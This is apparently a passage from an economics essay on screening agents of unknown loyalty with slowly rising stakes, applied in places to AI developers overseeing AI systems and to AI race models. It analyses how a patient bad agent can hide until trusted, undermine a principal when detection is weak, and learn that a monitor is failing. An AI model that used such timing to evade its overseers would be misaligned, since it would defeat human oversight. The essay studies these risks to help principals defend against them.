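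In theory, the sender should start with low trust, move to medium after one or two good rounds, and then go to high. A selfish receiver should betray the sender as soon as he gets medium trust, so only trustworthy receivers get high trust. The betrayals have to be spread out here as well, but with only one kind of selfish receiver and three levels of trust, the players spread them out by randomising. In the basic version, a selfish receiver returns low trust in the first round with probability 3/11. If the receiver returns low trust, the sender stays at low for another round about four times in five.

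After ten practice relationships, between 54% and 69% of senders started with low trust, depending on the payoffs, and at most 15% started with high trust. Over the first four rounds, between 30% and 50% of senders did what the theory predicts throughout, while random choices would have matched it less than 1% of the time. No other pattern was as common, and the predicted strategies earned senders the most. This is good evidence that many people will hold back even when they are free to start with high trust. But the slow path here has only two steps and the average relationship lasted four rounds, so a principal may still be unable to keep to a schedule that takes years.

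The other sessions allowed only high trust or none. In the basic version, pairs in these sessions captured 46% of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 33% when senders could build trust gradually. In another version, three of the eight partners were computers that always defaulted, and trust was less rewarding for senders. There the order reversed, with pairs capturing 1% under all-or-nothing trust and 13% under gradual trust. So when most partners are decent, a principal's freedom to be careful can leave the pair worse off, even though being careful is her best choice.

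The players Andreoni and colleagues studied took longer to learn to start small. In their first six games, an average of 61% proposed putting more of the stakes in the first round than in the second, and 36% proposed the opposite. By the last six of twenty games, 54% were starting small. In a separate session of forty games, the share starting small rose from 45% to 64%. Over twenty games, the average share of the stakes that players left for the second round rose from about 46% to 56%.

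These groups were small, with 44 players in the shorter sessions and 22 in the longer one, but their results went in the same direction. In the last ten games, pairs earned about 10% more when the players proposed the split than when a computer drew it at random. This is evidence that people learn to choose a slow path. The split was fixed before play began, so these players did not have to keep to that path, as the senders in Vienna and Konstanz did.

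### What the principal has to know

The schedule requires the principal to know how many agents are bad and how greedy they are. Suppose she believes that the bad types in the running example have x = 20, but they really have x = 15. Their speed limit is then 3.3% a month, so when the stakes climb at 5% they all prefer to wait. She takes the lack of betrayals as good news, but it should worry her, because the 2.5% a month she expected to lose are still in the group. After 27.7 months she gives the group full stakes, believing that everyone left is good and expecting 10 from then on. Half the group is still bad, and the true figure is 0.

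A principal who hires many people could notice that too few of them are betraying her, but a principal with a single agent can't tell a good agent from a patient bad one until the end.

The agent also has to know what the principal believes, because he is predicting when she will want to change the plan. If he thinks she considers 60% of agents good, he expects her to start at 0.36. When she starts at 0.25 instead, he may conclude that she will soon correct herself, and so he may wait. A principal who could commit might raise the stakes a little more slowly than the speed limit allows, to leave room for such suspicions. Without commitment she can't do this, because she would gain by speeding up. The only schedule that needs no promise therefore leaves no room for the agent to be unsure of her beliefs.

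Finally, she has to see every betrayal when it happens. She raises the stakes because another month without a betrayal makes it more likely that the agent is good. If he can betray her unnoticed, a month with no visible betrayal is weaker evidence, and she may be raising the stakes for someone who is already stealing.

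## Adjust the schedule when betrayal may go unseen

Suppose half of all employees steal from the firm constantly, and in any month the firm has an 18% chance of catching one who does. If an employee goes six months without being caught, the chance that they are honest rises only from 50% to 77%. It rises more slowly if the thieves steal less often, and not at all if they haven't started stealing yet. In the trust game, the principal sees every betrayal, so one month without a betrayal shows that an employee is honest if every dishonest employee would have betrayed the principal that month.

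When betrayal may go unseen, the agent can also betray more than once. In the trust game, a betrayal ends the relationship, so he has to choose between betraying now and betraying later. If the principal catches him only by chance, he can steal this month, probably keep his job, and steal more when the stakes go up.

### A slow rise and then a step

Kolb and Madsen (2023), in *Under Suspicion*, study an organization that suspects an agent of disloyalty. The organization sets the stakes, and a disloyal agent chooses when to undermine it. He can do this repeatedly, and the organization detects it only by chance. If the organization can commit to a schedule, the best one has two phases. The stakes rise gradually in the untrusted phase, then jump to a higher level for the trusted phase.

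A small model with the same ingredients helps explain this shape. Its assumptions, formulas and numbers are not Kolb and Madsen's.

- At stakes α, any agent's work brings the principal α a month.
- A good type never undermines her. A bad type who does so constantly costs her kα a month, where k is more than 1.
- She catches a constant underminer at a rate of d a month and dismisses him. An agent who undermines her half the time does half the damage and runs half the risk.
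- A bad type gains whatever she loses and loses whatever she gains, so he is more like a spy than a thief.

Let r = 0.1, k = 5 and d = 0.2, and let half of all agents be good. (A rate of 0.2 is the 18% monthly chance above.)

Once the stakes are at 1 for good, a bad agent has nothing to wait for and undermines her constantly. He gains k − 1 = 4 a month until she catches him, which is worth 4/(r + d), or 13.3. Just before the step, he gains 5α a month by undermining her, but he runs a risk of 0.2 a month of losing that 13.3, which costs him 2.67 a month. So he is willing to undermine her before the step as long as the stakes are at least 2.67/5, or 0.53. In general, this level is

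d(k − 1) / (k(r + d)).

She can therefore raise the stakes straight from 0.53 to 1 without giving him a reason to delay betrayal. If she raised them from 0.3 to 1, he would behave until the increase.

The same balance sets the pace before the step. Let W be what the rest of the job is worth to a bad agent. He is indifferent about undermining her when kα = dW. If he behaves for a month, he has helped her to earn α, which he counts as a loss, and he has waited a month for W. He accepts this only if W grows by r + α/W, so W and the stakes both grow at

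r + d/k,

which is 14% a month here. In the trust game the speed limit was always below r. The stakes can rise faster here because good behaviour costs a spy something and undermining her only puts his job at risk.

The step should come once full stakes stop losing money from month to month. If p is the share of good types among the remaining agents, full stakes bring in 1 − k(1 − p) a month, which reaches zero when p = 1 − 1/k, or 80%. Until then, the bad agents undermine her just enough to cancel her income. If they did less, she would gain by raising the stakes immediately, and if they did more, she would gain by cutting them. At that intensity she catches d/k, or 4%, of the remaining agents each month. All of them are bad, so p also grows by 4% a month, and the untrusted phase lasts

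(k/d) × ln((1 − 1/k)/q)

months, where q is the share of good types at the start. In the example this is 11.75 months, and the stakes start at 0.10.

By the time the principal moves to full stakes, she has caught three quarters of the disloyal agents. But a fifth of the agents she now trusts with full stakes are still disloyal, and they undermine her constantly from then on. She makes the move because it has become worth the risk, though she has not confirmed that any agent is loyal. After another year without a detection, the chance that an agent is disloyal is about 2%.

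The model simplifies the bad agent's behaviour. In it, he undermines the principal 40% of the time at first and steadily more often after that, whereas Kolb and Madsen find that the intensity of undermining both rises and falls.

### Why the planned step does not undo the plan

The principal could still skip the rest of the untrusted phase. Here is what she would expect from skipping it at various dates, compared with keeping to the schedule.

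| Month | Stakes | Good types among those left | Keep | Jump to full stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 50% | 1.03 | −1.67 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 59% | 1.80 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 69% | 3.15 | 2.73 |
| 11.75 | 0.53, then 1 | 80% | 5.33 | 5.33 |

Jumping loses her money at every date before the planned one. In plan A she learned nothing from the slow months after the first day, but in this model they keep producing evidence. She can raise the stakes today, but she can't get the next few months' detections any sooner.

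The agent also gains nothing by waiting for the step, even though he knows its date. In plan A, he would have lost the whole prize by betraying her before a jump. Here he can undermine her when the stakes are 0.53 and still have a good chance of being there when they reach 1.

She also has no reason to stall. The schedule is worth α/r to her throughout the untrusted phase, as in Hua and Watson's renegotiation-proof schedule, so she gains nothing by repeating a month.

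### When the promise adds nothing

Kolb and Madsen find that an organization follows the same policy whether or not it can commit. Commitment is therefore unnecessary in their setting, unlike in the trust game.

In the small model, good agents behave the same way whatever the principal does, and bad agents want her to do as badly as possible. She and the bad agents are therefore playing a zero-sum game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in such a game, if both sides can randomise, neither gains or loses by having to fix its plan first. A binding promise can't help the principal because all it does is fix her plan first.

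The argument that she needs no promise doesn't depend on random detection, since it would work just as well if she saw every betrayal. It fails once the two sides have something to share, as they did in Plan B, which needed her promise not to stall. It holds for a spy because he wants nothing that she would be glad to give him. Most dishonest employees are not spies and do value their salaries, so I would be slow to apply the result to them.

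### Paying for checks

In *Trust with Evidence*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) studies random checks in a relationship where the two sides do have something to share. The example is a visa officer who should study each application before deciding. Studying takes effort, and he favours one decision whatever the file contains. His wage is fixed, but the immigration authority can pay to audit his work, ask less of him in future, or dismiss him. The authority knows his bias from the start, so it has no hidden types to screen. Trusting him more means checking him less often.

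An officer without any bias works only if the chance of an audit, multiplied by what the job will be worth to him after he passes it, covers his effort. Suppose he earns 1 a month, studying the files each month takes effort equivalent to losing 0.5, and a payoff next month is worth 90% of one today. If he has to work forever, the job is worth 5 to him, and the authority has to audit him in 11.1% of months. If the authority promises that he can stop working and keep his wage once he has passed an audit, passing is worth 10, and auditing him in 5.6% of months is enough. If he has to pass three audits before he can stop, the rates are 9.7% before the first, 8.3% before the second and 5.6% before the third.

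A single reward at the end makes every earlier stage easier to police. Ahmadzadeh calls this snowballing and finds that it is always worth eventually letting the officer off some work, even when audits cost very little and bad decisions do a lot of harm.

But the authority can't credibly offer permanent retirement, because an officer who has stopped working is a net loss and it would rather dismiss him. It can offer a lighter workload without a promise, since an officer who still works some of the time can be worth keeping. Dismissal also requires no promise. If the officer's bias is strong enough relative to how burdensome effort is, the authority eventually dismisses him after a run of unaudited decisions in the direction he favours, even though he decided every one correctly. If the authority could commit, it would permanently retire him with some probability, but the pattern would otherwise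 be much the same.

The audits must also be worth carrying out. In equilibrium the officer always does his work when he is supposed to, so the authority learns nothing new from an audit. It pays for one only because both sides would notice if it skipped an audit that was due, and the relationship would then collapse. This works as long as the future of the relationship, discounted by a month, is worth at least the price of the audit. A principal who can't make long promises can therefore still use checks and modest rewards, as long as she would want to carry out each of them when the time came.

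### Better detection or a slower schedule

When betrayal may go unseen, the principal can wait longer before extending full trust or spend more on detecting it. In the small model, with everything else unchanged, better detection has these effects:

| Detection rate a month | Months before the step | Starting stakes | Stakes just before the step | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.5 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
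| 0.2 | 11.8 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| 0.4 | 5.9 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 2.22 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 3.31 |

If she could recognise bad types on sight, she would expect 5.

At a detection rate of 0.2, doubling the rate more than doubles what the relationship is worth to her. Doubling the length of the untrusted phase instead lowers that value from 1.03 to 0.62, and she would need to bind herself with a promise to go that slowly. Waiting longer is the right choice when detection is poor and she can't improve it. At a rate of 0.1, stepping up after 11.75 months would leave her with a loss of 0.25, while waiting the full 23.5 months brings her a gain of 0.24, which is still very small for about two years of caution.

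A slow schedule may also discourage good agents. Abraham and Krcal (2026), in *(De)Motivational Effects of Feeling (Dis)Trusted*, found that workers given less responsibility put in less effort when this was a deliberate decision than when it happened by chance. Workers who learned that they were trusted more put in more effort, but this effect was smaller and less reliable. The models leave out this discouragement because their good types don't mind being suspected.

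Better detection helps only if the principal knows how good it is. Suppose she believes her detection rate is 0.2, but it is really 0.1 and the agent knows it. A bad agent then behaves for about ten weeks and undermines her constantly after that. On the planned date for the step, 28% of the agents with clean records are bad instead of 20%. She expects full trust to be worth 5.3 from then on, but it is worth 1.5. A developer of AI agents could make the same mistake if its monitoring has gaps it doesn't know about.

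The agent may also be learning how well the principal can detect betrayal. Marinovic and Szydlowski (2020), in *Monitoring with Career Concerns*, model a monitor whose ability to detect manipulation is uncertain and needs investment to maintain. Each time the agent gets away with manipulation, he thinks less of her ability and becomes more willing to try again. A clean record can therefore reassure the principal while emboldening the agent. As his opinion of her falls, the monitor also has less reason to invest, and she lets her ability decay even though she could have prevented manipulation for ever.

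The principal may have some choice about how to respond to a betrayal she detects. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies deception that stays hidden unless the other side inspects, and finds that a punishment of limited length supports the same inspection rule as ending the relationship. This helps a principal who can't easily replace her agent, because her threat to punish him is more believable if carrying it out doesn't mean losing him.

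Monitoring is easiest to cut after it has found no betrayal for many months. A principal who cuts it during the untrusted phase should also postpone the next increase in stakes, because each further month without a detected betrayal is then weaker evidence that the agent can be trusted.

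## Allow for rivals and outside options

So far the agent has had nobody else to work for, and the principal has lost only time by waiting. With competition, an agent on low stakes may leave for someone who offers high stakes at once, and a rival may take the market while the principal is still raising the stakes. Two new partners may also agree to skip a test that everybody else insists on.

### An agent who can start again

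Suppose a good type with x = 5 in the running example can betray one employer and start with another the next day, and nobody checks his record. Every employer uses the schedule that needs no promise, which starts at 0.25 and is worth about 4.4 to him. If he betrays on his first day, he gets 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 and then starts a new schedule worth about 4.4. So he does better by betraying one employer after another than by staying with any of them. He stays honest only if he expects a betrayal to put him out of work for at least 3.4 months.

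If employers do check records, he can't do this, but rivals may then look for agents with clean records and offer them full stakes. To the agent, such an offer is as good as a jump by the principal, and even a small chance of one each month can make a bad agent wait. So even if the principal has bound herself never to jump, her screening can fail because of what other firms might do. If a rival does make the offer, the rival suffers the betrayal, but the principal loses the good agents she has spent months testing.

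### Why each new pair would like to skip the test

Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, asked how people can keep cooperating when they can always start again with someone new. In her answer, every relationship begins with a "bond", a period in which both partners get less than they could. Someone who betrays a partner then has to go through that period again with the next one.

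Ghosh and Ray (1996), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, studied the same problem in a community where nobody knows how a stranger has behaved before. They returned to it in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (2023), which gives formulas for the size of the bond. Here is an example that uses them. Two partners each earn 1 a month at full stakes, and a payoff next month is worth 0.9 of the same payoff today, so cooperating for ever is worth 10. Either partner can betray the other and gain an extra 2 that month. If a new relationship is worth W, betrayal doesn't pay as long as

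0.9 × (10 − W) ≥ 2,

so W can be at most 7.78. If new partners started at full stakes, W would be 10 and everybody would betray. The early months therefore have to destroy at least 2.22 of value. The quickest way to do this is to have no cooperation for two months, about 60% of full stakes in the third, and full stakes after that. Expensive gifts at the start, such as engagement rings and lavish business dinners, can do the same job.

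But any two people who have just met would rather skip the slow start. If they go straight to full stakes, each gets 10 instead of 7.78. They can still trust each other, because a partner who cheats will have to go through the slow start with somebody else. Since every pair can reason this way, they all skip it. A cheater then loses nothing by starting again with someone new, so cooperation collapses.

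This resembles the jump in plan A, but here the people who benefit from the test are outside the relationship. Each pair's slow start discourages cheating in all the other pairs, but no pair has a reason to start slowly for the others' benefit.

Kranton found that the temptation disappears if each new partner is uncertain enough about how much the other values the future. Ghosh and Ray got a similar result by adding people who care only about the present and betray their partners at any positive stakes. Their presence gives a patient person a selfish reason to begin with a small test. It also makes starting again less attractive, since someone who leaves a good partner may go through several bad ones before finding another.

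However, Ghosh and Ray prove that the arrangement works only if the share of patient people is below a threshold. In the example above, the threshold is about 39% when the stakes of the test are close to zero. If 80% of people were patient, starting again would be worth 8.8, only 1.2 less than continuing, and losing that 1.2 would not deter anyone from taking the extra 2. The later work also shows that when the arrangement does work, no community-wide rule could make patient people better off, given that nobody can see anyone's record.

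This doesn't make plan A work. The impatient people in Ghosh and Ray's model can't wait, so one month exposes them all and the pair can then safely jump to full stakes. Plan A's bad types, however, would wait for the jump. For a community with many degrees of patience, Ghosh and Ray expect the stakes to rise steadily and then level off, but they describe this as continuing research. They too doubt that partners could keep later stakes low just to drive out impatient types sooner.

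In a version of the model where only one side can cheat, Ghosh and Ray find that cooperation grows when principals have more bargaining power. Powerful principals keep new agents on poor terms for longer, so an agent who cheats one of them has more to lose. When principals compete for agents, they bid up those early terms, which benefits new agents but means agents have less to lose by cheating.

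### What happened when more lenders arrived

Lending is a good place to look for these effects because lenders often start with a small loan and offer more to borrowers who repay. Ghosh and Ray cite a study of rural Pakistan in which lenders gave new clients a "testing loan".

McIntosh, de Janvry and Sadoulet (2005), in *How Rising Competition Among Microfinance Institutions Affects Incumbent Lenders*, studied FINCA Uganda, which lent small sums without collateral to groups whose members guaranteed each other's loans. They followed 766 groups from December 1998 to August 2002, while other lenders were moving into the groups' areas, and compared each group before and after a competitor arrived, allowing for trends that affected all groups. The figures here come from the August 2004 version of the article.

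Borrowers did not leave FINCA in greater numbers, and their loans stayed about the same size. But the share of a group's members with an excellent repayment record, which averaged 10.6%, fell by about 1.1 percentage points when a lender to smaller groups was present and by 2.1 points for each additional lender to individuals. Savings with FINCA averaged $54 overall but were about $24 lower where there was a lender to individuals. The damage was modest, since the share of members with very poor repayment did not clearly change. Repayment was slightly better where there were more lenders of FINCA's own kind.

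McIntosh and colleagues think that borrowers were staying with FINCA and taking extra loans elsewhere. If so, the borrowers were raising the stakes themselves. Someone who owes three lenders gains three times as much by defaulting on all of them, even if each lender has kept its own loan small. But the researchers had no data from the other lenders, so they inferred the extra loans from repayment and savings patterns, and they had to rely on borrowers' memories of when competitors arrived. They didn't compare fast and slow loan schedules, so the study can't show that competition made a slow schedule fail.

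The obvious remedy is for lenders to share information. A list of defaulters stops people from cheating one lender and moving to the next, but it doesn't show how much a borrower with a clean record already owes. In McIntosh and Wydick's *Competition and Microfinance* (2005), a theoretical model, the most impatient borrowers take several loans because lenders can't see their total debt, and everyone gets worse terms. Loan officers in Uganda met informally to discuss clients, which may explain why there was no wave of defaults. McIntosh and colleagues suggest a credit bureau that records total debts, but Uganda didn't have one, so they couldn't test the idea.

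Bolivia did have a shared registry, and *Please, stay put* (2018), a working paper, uses its records from January 1995 to June 2004. All regulated lenders had to report their loans every month and use the shared information when deciding whom to lend to. During this period, consumer lenders began to compete with established microfinance lenders. The study matched borrowers who moved from a microfinance lender to a consumer lender with similar borrowers who moved to another microfinance lender. The consumer lenders' loans were riskier, probably because these lenders lacked the personal knowledge of borrowers that a registry doesn't record. The original lenders then offered better terms to keep these borrowers, and the new loans they made to them were riskier than the old ones.

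The registry covered everyone throughout, so we can't learn from the study how much worse things would have been without it. But lenders who could see a borrower's whole debt still loosened their terms when a competitor appeared. A principal learns more about the agent from a shared record, but that doesn't make her more willing to lose him.

### The chance of being overtaken

An AI system can't resign and join a competitor, so an AI developer has more reason to worry about rivals in the market than about the system leaving. If a rival has a 5% chance each month of overtaking the principal, it has about a 50% chance of doing so during plan A's 13.9-month climb, and about a 75% chance during the 27.7 months of the schedule that needs no promise. If the monthly chance is 1%, the chance during plan A is only 13%. A principal who cites a rival as a reason to hurry should therefore give a rough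 estimate of the monthly chance.

A large chance of being overtaken doesn't by itself justify full trust. Suppose the threat lasts only until the principal reaches full stakes, she gets nothing more if the rival wins, and the agent's prospects are the same whoever wins. With r = 0.1, c = 10 and bad types near x = 20, as before, her choices are worth the following.

| Share of good agents | Slow schedule, no rival | Slow schedule, 5% monthly threat | Full trust at once |
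|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.53 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 3.60 | 2.27 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 4.90 | 3.27 | 4.00 |
| 80% | 6.40 | 4.68 | 6.00 |

Without a rival, the slow schedule is always better. With the 5% threat, full trust is better when more than about 62% of agents are good. A bigger threat lowers that threshold by making waiting less valuable, but never below 50%, because full trust in a group that is less than half good loses money even if it wins the market.

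The cases where going slowly is better at first are more awkward. Suppose half of the agents are good, so the principal starts slowly. If the bad ones leave on schedule, the share of good agents reaches 62% after about nine months, and from then on she would rather jump to full stakes. A bad agent who foresees this will wait, because betraying at the start is worth 5 to him and waiting nine months for the jump is worth about 10. The rival has then only moved the betrayals from low stakes to high ones. When the principal jumps, she expects full trust to be worth 2.5, but it is worth nothing because half the agents are still bad.

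The principal should start with lower stakes and can safely raise them faster if being overtaken by a rival would end the agent's future too. Suppose that being overtaken closes the firm and leaves him with nothing, and that the threat never ends. Both sides then discount the future at 15% a month instead of 10%. A bad agent with x = 20 has less reason to wait, so his speed limit rises from 5% a month to 10%. The schedule that needs no promise now starts at 0.18 instead of 0.25 and reaches full stakes in 17.3 months instead of 27.7. However, the line between good and bad types also falls from x = 10 to about 6.7, so an employee who was trustworthy in a secure firm may not be in one that could close next year.

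### Races to build a technology

These calculations treat the rival's speed as fixed, but in a race each side's speed depends on what it expects the others to do. Models of such races mostly leave out the agent and represent caution as a single choice between safety and speed, so we can use them to study the pressure on the principal but not screening.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016, describes an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity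 between teams.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit cut, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous. These effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en),

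or full safety if that number is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five produce an 80% chance. If the teams know their own capabilities, or everybody's, the chances rise to 67% and 83%. More rivals usually make things worse, though not always. When capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is then less likely to win.

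Later models let the race unfold over time or give the teams limited resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects success to leave it worse off on average.

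*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies how the number of rivals affects the speed and risk of AI development. AI laboratories choose how much computing power to spend on making their models more capable, in a race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Two labs take about 28 months with a 53% risk of catastrophe, three take 18 months with a 75% risk, and four take about 15 months with an 81% risk. If one rule set the same pace for all labs in the three-lab race and maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months with a 6% risk.

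Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both are assumptions, so the model's comparisons are more informative than its absolute numbers. In the model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083, while labs under the common rule accept it for 0.0025. (The 75% risk corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39.) A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule would, and near the race's starting point its rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. But by Gan's formula, a lab that arrives a year after two rivals that arrive together still has about a 17% chance of the commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

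Rivals can also restrain each other if they can see and respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, steady joint restraint isn't an equilibrium. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and a permanent race is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm that slows down alone in this range may simply lose its lead.

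Knowing a rival's capability can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on whether firms can react. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it increases the danger because teams choose their safety only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react, so a firm that secretly races ahead gains only until the other notices. The longer firms hide new AI models before release, the harder restraint is to sustain. Gan considers a more extreme kind of openness, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is delayed and incomplete, so it would achieve less.

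*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race. Pairs of players chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. In later analysis of 338 players, the clearest predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. Despite the paper's title, falling behind had a weaker effect, which was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Each player's unsafe moves put only that player at risk, so the experiment didn't test how people treat the risk of a disaster that would hit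 everyone.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of an enormous shared disaster wouldn't slow a race already under way. If the rival's system would ruin both sides anyway, the loss from ruin is the same whether a firm deploys or waits, so it doesn't affect the decision. The apparent conflict with Fudenberg and Koh comes from different assumptions about whether waiting makes anyone safer. Tan's firms assume the rival will go ahead regardless, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model a pause can reduce the danger and the rival may pause too.

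A developer that wants to hurry because of a rival therefore has to show that finishing first would lower the chance of disaster, for instance because its own system is safer. If the two systems are equally dangerous, hurrying only brings the disaster forward and changes who causes it. And if the developer finishes first by cutting short its safety tests, it weakens its own argument, because those tests would have shown whether its system is safe.

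## Choose what will bind the principal

To hold the principal to a slow schedule, a device has to cost her more than she would gain by jumping. In plan A that gain is 2.5 on the first day, on the scale where an honest agent at full stakes is worth 10, and it falls below 0.1 within a year. The schedule that needs no promise holds on its own until something gives her an extra reason to hurry. With a 5% monthly threat from a rival, she starts to gain from jumping in month nine. The gain peaks at about 1.4 around month 21 and disappears when she reaches full stakes. A device that costs her 1.5 would stop her jumping there, but it wouldn't protect plan A. (Plan B needs protection from a stall instead, and a veto for the agent provides it.)

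The agent also has to believe in the device. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, measure a central bank's credibility by the chance that it breaks its promise in any period, and we can do the same in the trust game. If the stakes rise 4% a month and the speed limit is 5%, the schedule still works at half stakes when the agent suspects up to a 1% monthly chance of a jump to full stakes. At quarter stakes, that jump would quadruple the agent's prize instead of doubling it, so the schedule works only if the suspected chance is at most 0.33% a month, or about 4% a year. The device therefore has to be most reliable at the beginning, when the stakes are lowest and people worry least.

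### Other agents who are watching

A principal who deals with many agents may keep her word to one because the others would react if she broke it. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025), in *Turning the Ratchet*, work out when that threat is enough. Their principal employs many workers whose production costs differ, and each worker's costs are known only to him. Once she learns that a worker's costs are low, she would like to pay him less for each unit. He foresees this and hides his ability, which economists call the ratchet effect.

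The principal can bind herself only for the current month. To get efficient workers to come forward, she promises each of them a period of generous pay, after which she pays him no more than his costs. All the workers can see whether she keeps these promises, and if she breaks one, no other worker will ever come forward.

This example uses their formulas. Output of q is worth 2√q to the principal, and each unit costs an inefficient worker 3 and an efficient one 2. Everyone discounts the future by 1% a month, and one efficient worker comes forward each month.

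- The best she can earn from a worker is 1/3 a month if he is inefficient and 1/2 if he is efficient and she knows it. Identifying one efficient worker therefore brings her an extra 1/6 a month, worth 16.5 in total from next month.
- An efficient worker who hides makes 1/9 of a unit, is paid 3 a unit, and pockets 1/9 a month. If she lets him make 1/3 of a unit at the same price once he comes forward, he pockets 1/3 a month. About 40 months of this make up for everything he could have gained by hiding.
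- At any time, then, she owes generous pay to about 40 workers. Paying each of them costs her 0.345 a month compared with exploiting him, or 13.9 altogether.

Each month she can save 13.9 by breaking all her promises, but she would then lose the next worker's information, which is worth 16.5. The comparison is the same every month, so she keeps waiting. If an efficient worker's costs were 2.5 instead of 2, the information would be worth only 6.6 and even the cheapest reward scheme would cost about 8.5 a month, so no efficient worker would believe her. Ekmekci and colleagues prove that when everyone is patient enough and efficient workers aren't too large a share of the total, this comparison determines whether all the efficient workers eventually come forward, some each month, or none do.

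The workers can't all come forward at once, because the principal would then have nothing left to learn and no reason to pay them. For the same reason, the device fails with a fixed, finite group of workers. She would cheat the last one to come forward, so he stays silent, which makes the one before him the last, and so on back to the first. The device works again if new workers arrive steadily, and if turnover is fast enough, it works even when the comparison above is unfavorable.

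In the trust game, the matching punishment for a jump is that later bad agents wait for a jump of their own. This is harder to trigger, because a worker who loses promised pay complains to his colleagues, while an employee promoted early has no reason to complain. Schelling (1956) points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a pledge of reputation works only if others can see both the original position and the final outcome, so the manager would have to publish her schedule and the date of every promotion. If her reputation is failing to bind her, fewer new employees betray her in the early months than the schedule predicts. Reputation binds her least when she expects to stop hiring, and the same is true of an AI developer that thinks its next system is the last one it will have to screen.

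### Somebody else decides

The manager could hand promotions to a personnel officer who doesn't share her reasons to hurry. Rogoff (1985) makes a similar proposal for central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. Society can sometimes do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation than society does. Inflation is then lower, but employment swings too much after large supply shocks, so the banker's extra dislike of inflation should be limited.

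In the trust game, a cautious officer may not be enough to keep the stakes rising slowly. In plan A, all the bad types are gone after the first day, so even an officer who is terrified of betrayal has no reason to fear a jump in stakes. Some risk remains in the example with the rival, but an officer who counts every loss three times would still jump after about 21 months instead of nine. Removing the temptation completely requires an officer who gains nothing from higher stakes or who can't change her instructions. Schelling gives the example of a buyer's agent who is authorized to pay no more than $16,000 and whose directors can't meet again for several months.

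The principal may also take the decision back. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argues that a contract between a government and its central bank only moves the temptation from the bank to the government. *The Time Inconsistency of Delegation-Based Time Inconsistency Solutions in Monetary Policy* proves a stronger result in a standard model: imposing a loss on the government for replacing the central banker solves the problem only if the government is infinitely unwilling to change his contract. In the trust game, a finite loss is enough, because the gain from a jump is limited. If dismissing the officer lowers the principal's payoff by more than 2.5, she won't do it to escape from plan A.

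Recent events in the United States show how such protection can weaken. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause. In August 2025 President Trump said he was removing Governor Lisa Cook. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains that the court kept her in office by five votes to four because he had not given her enough notice or a chance to be heard. On the same day, the court ended nearly a century of protection for officials at most other independent agencies. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) adds that a president who establishes legal cause more carefully could still dismiss Fed governors. Anyone relying on the Fed's independence had ten months' warning that it was in doubt, because the attempt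 to remove a delegate came well before any change in the delegates' decisions.

### A penalty owed to an outsider

The principal could promise someone a large sum if she ever jumps. Schelling describes a house buyer who would pay up to $20,000 but makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can see that the buyer would now lose money by paying more. But Schelling also notes that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

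A penalty for leaving plan A has the same weakness. After the first day, a jump is worth 2.5 to the principal and another 2.5 to the agent. Suppose she has promised to pay an outsider 100 if she jumps. He gets nothing if she keeps to the schedule, so he gains by selling her a release at any price up to 5, the combined gain from the jump, and he would do the same if the penalty were 1,000.

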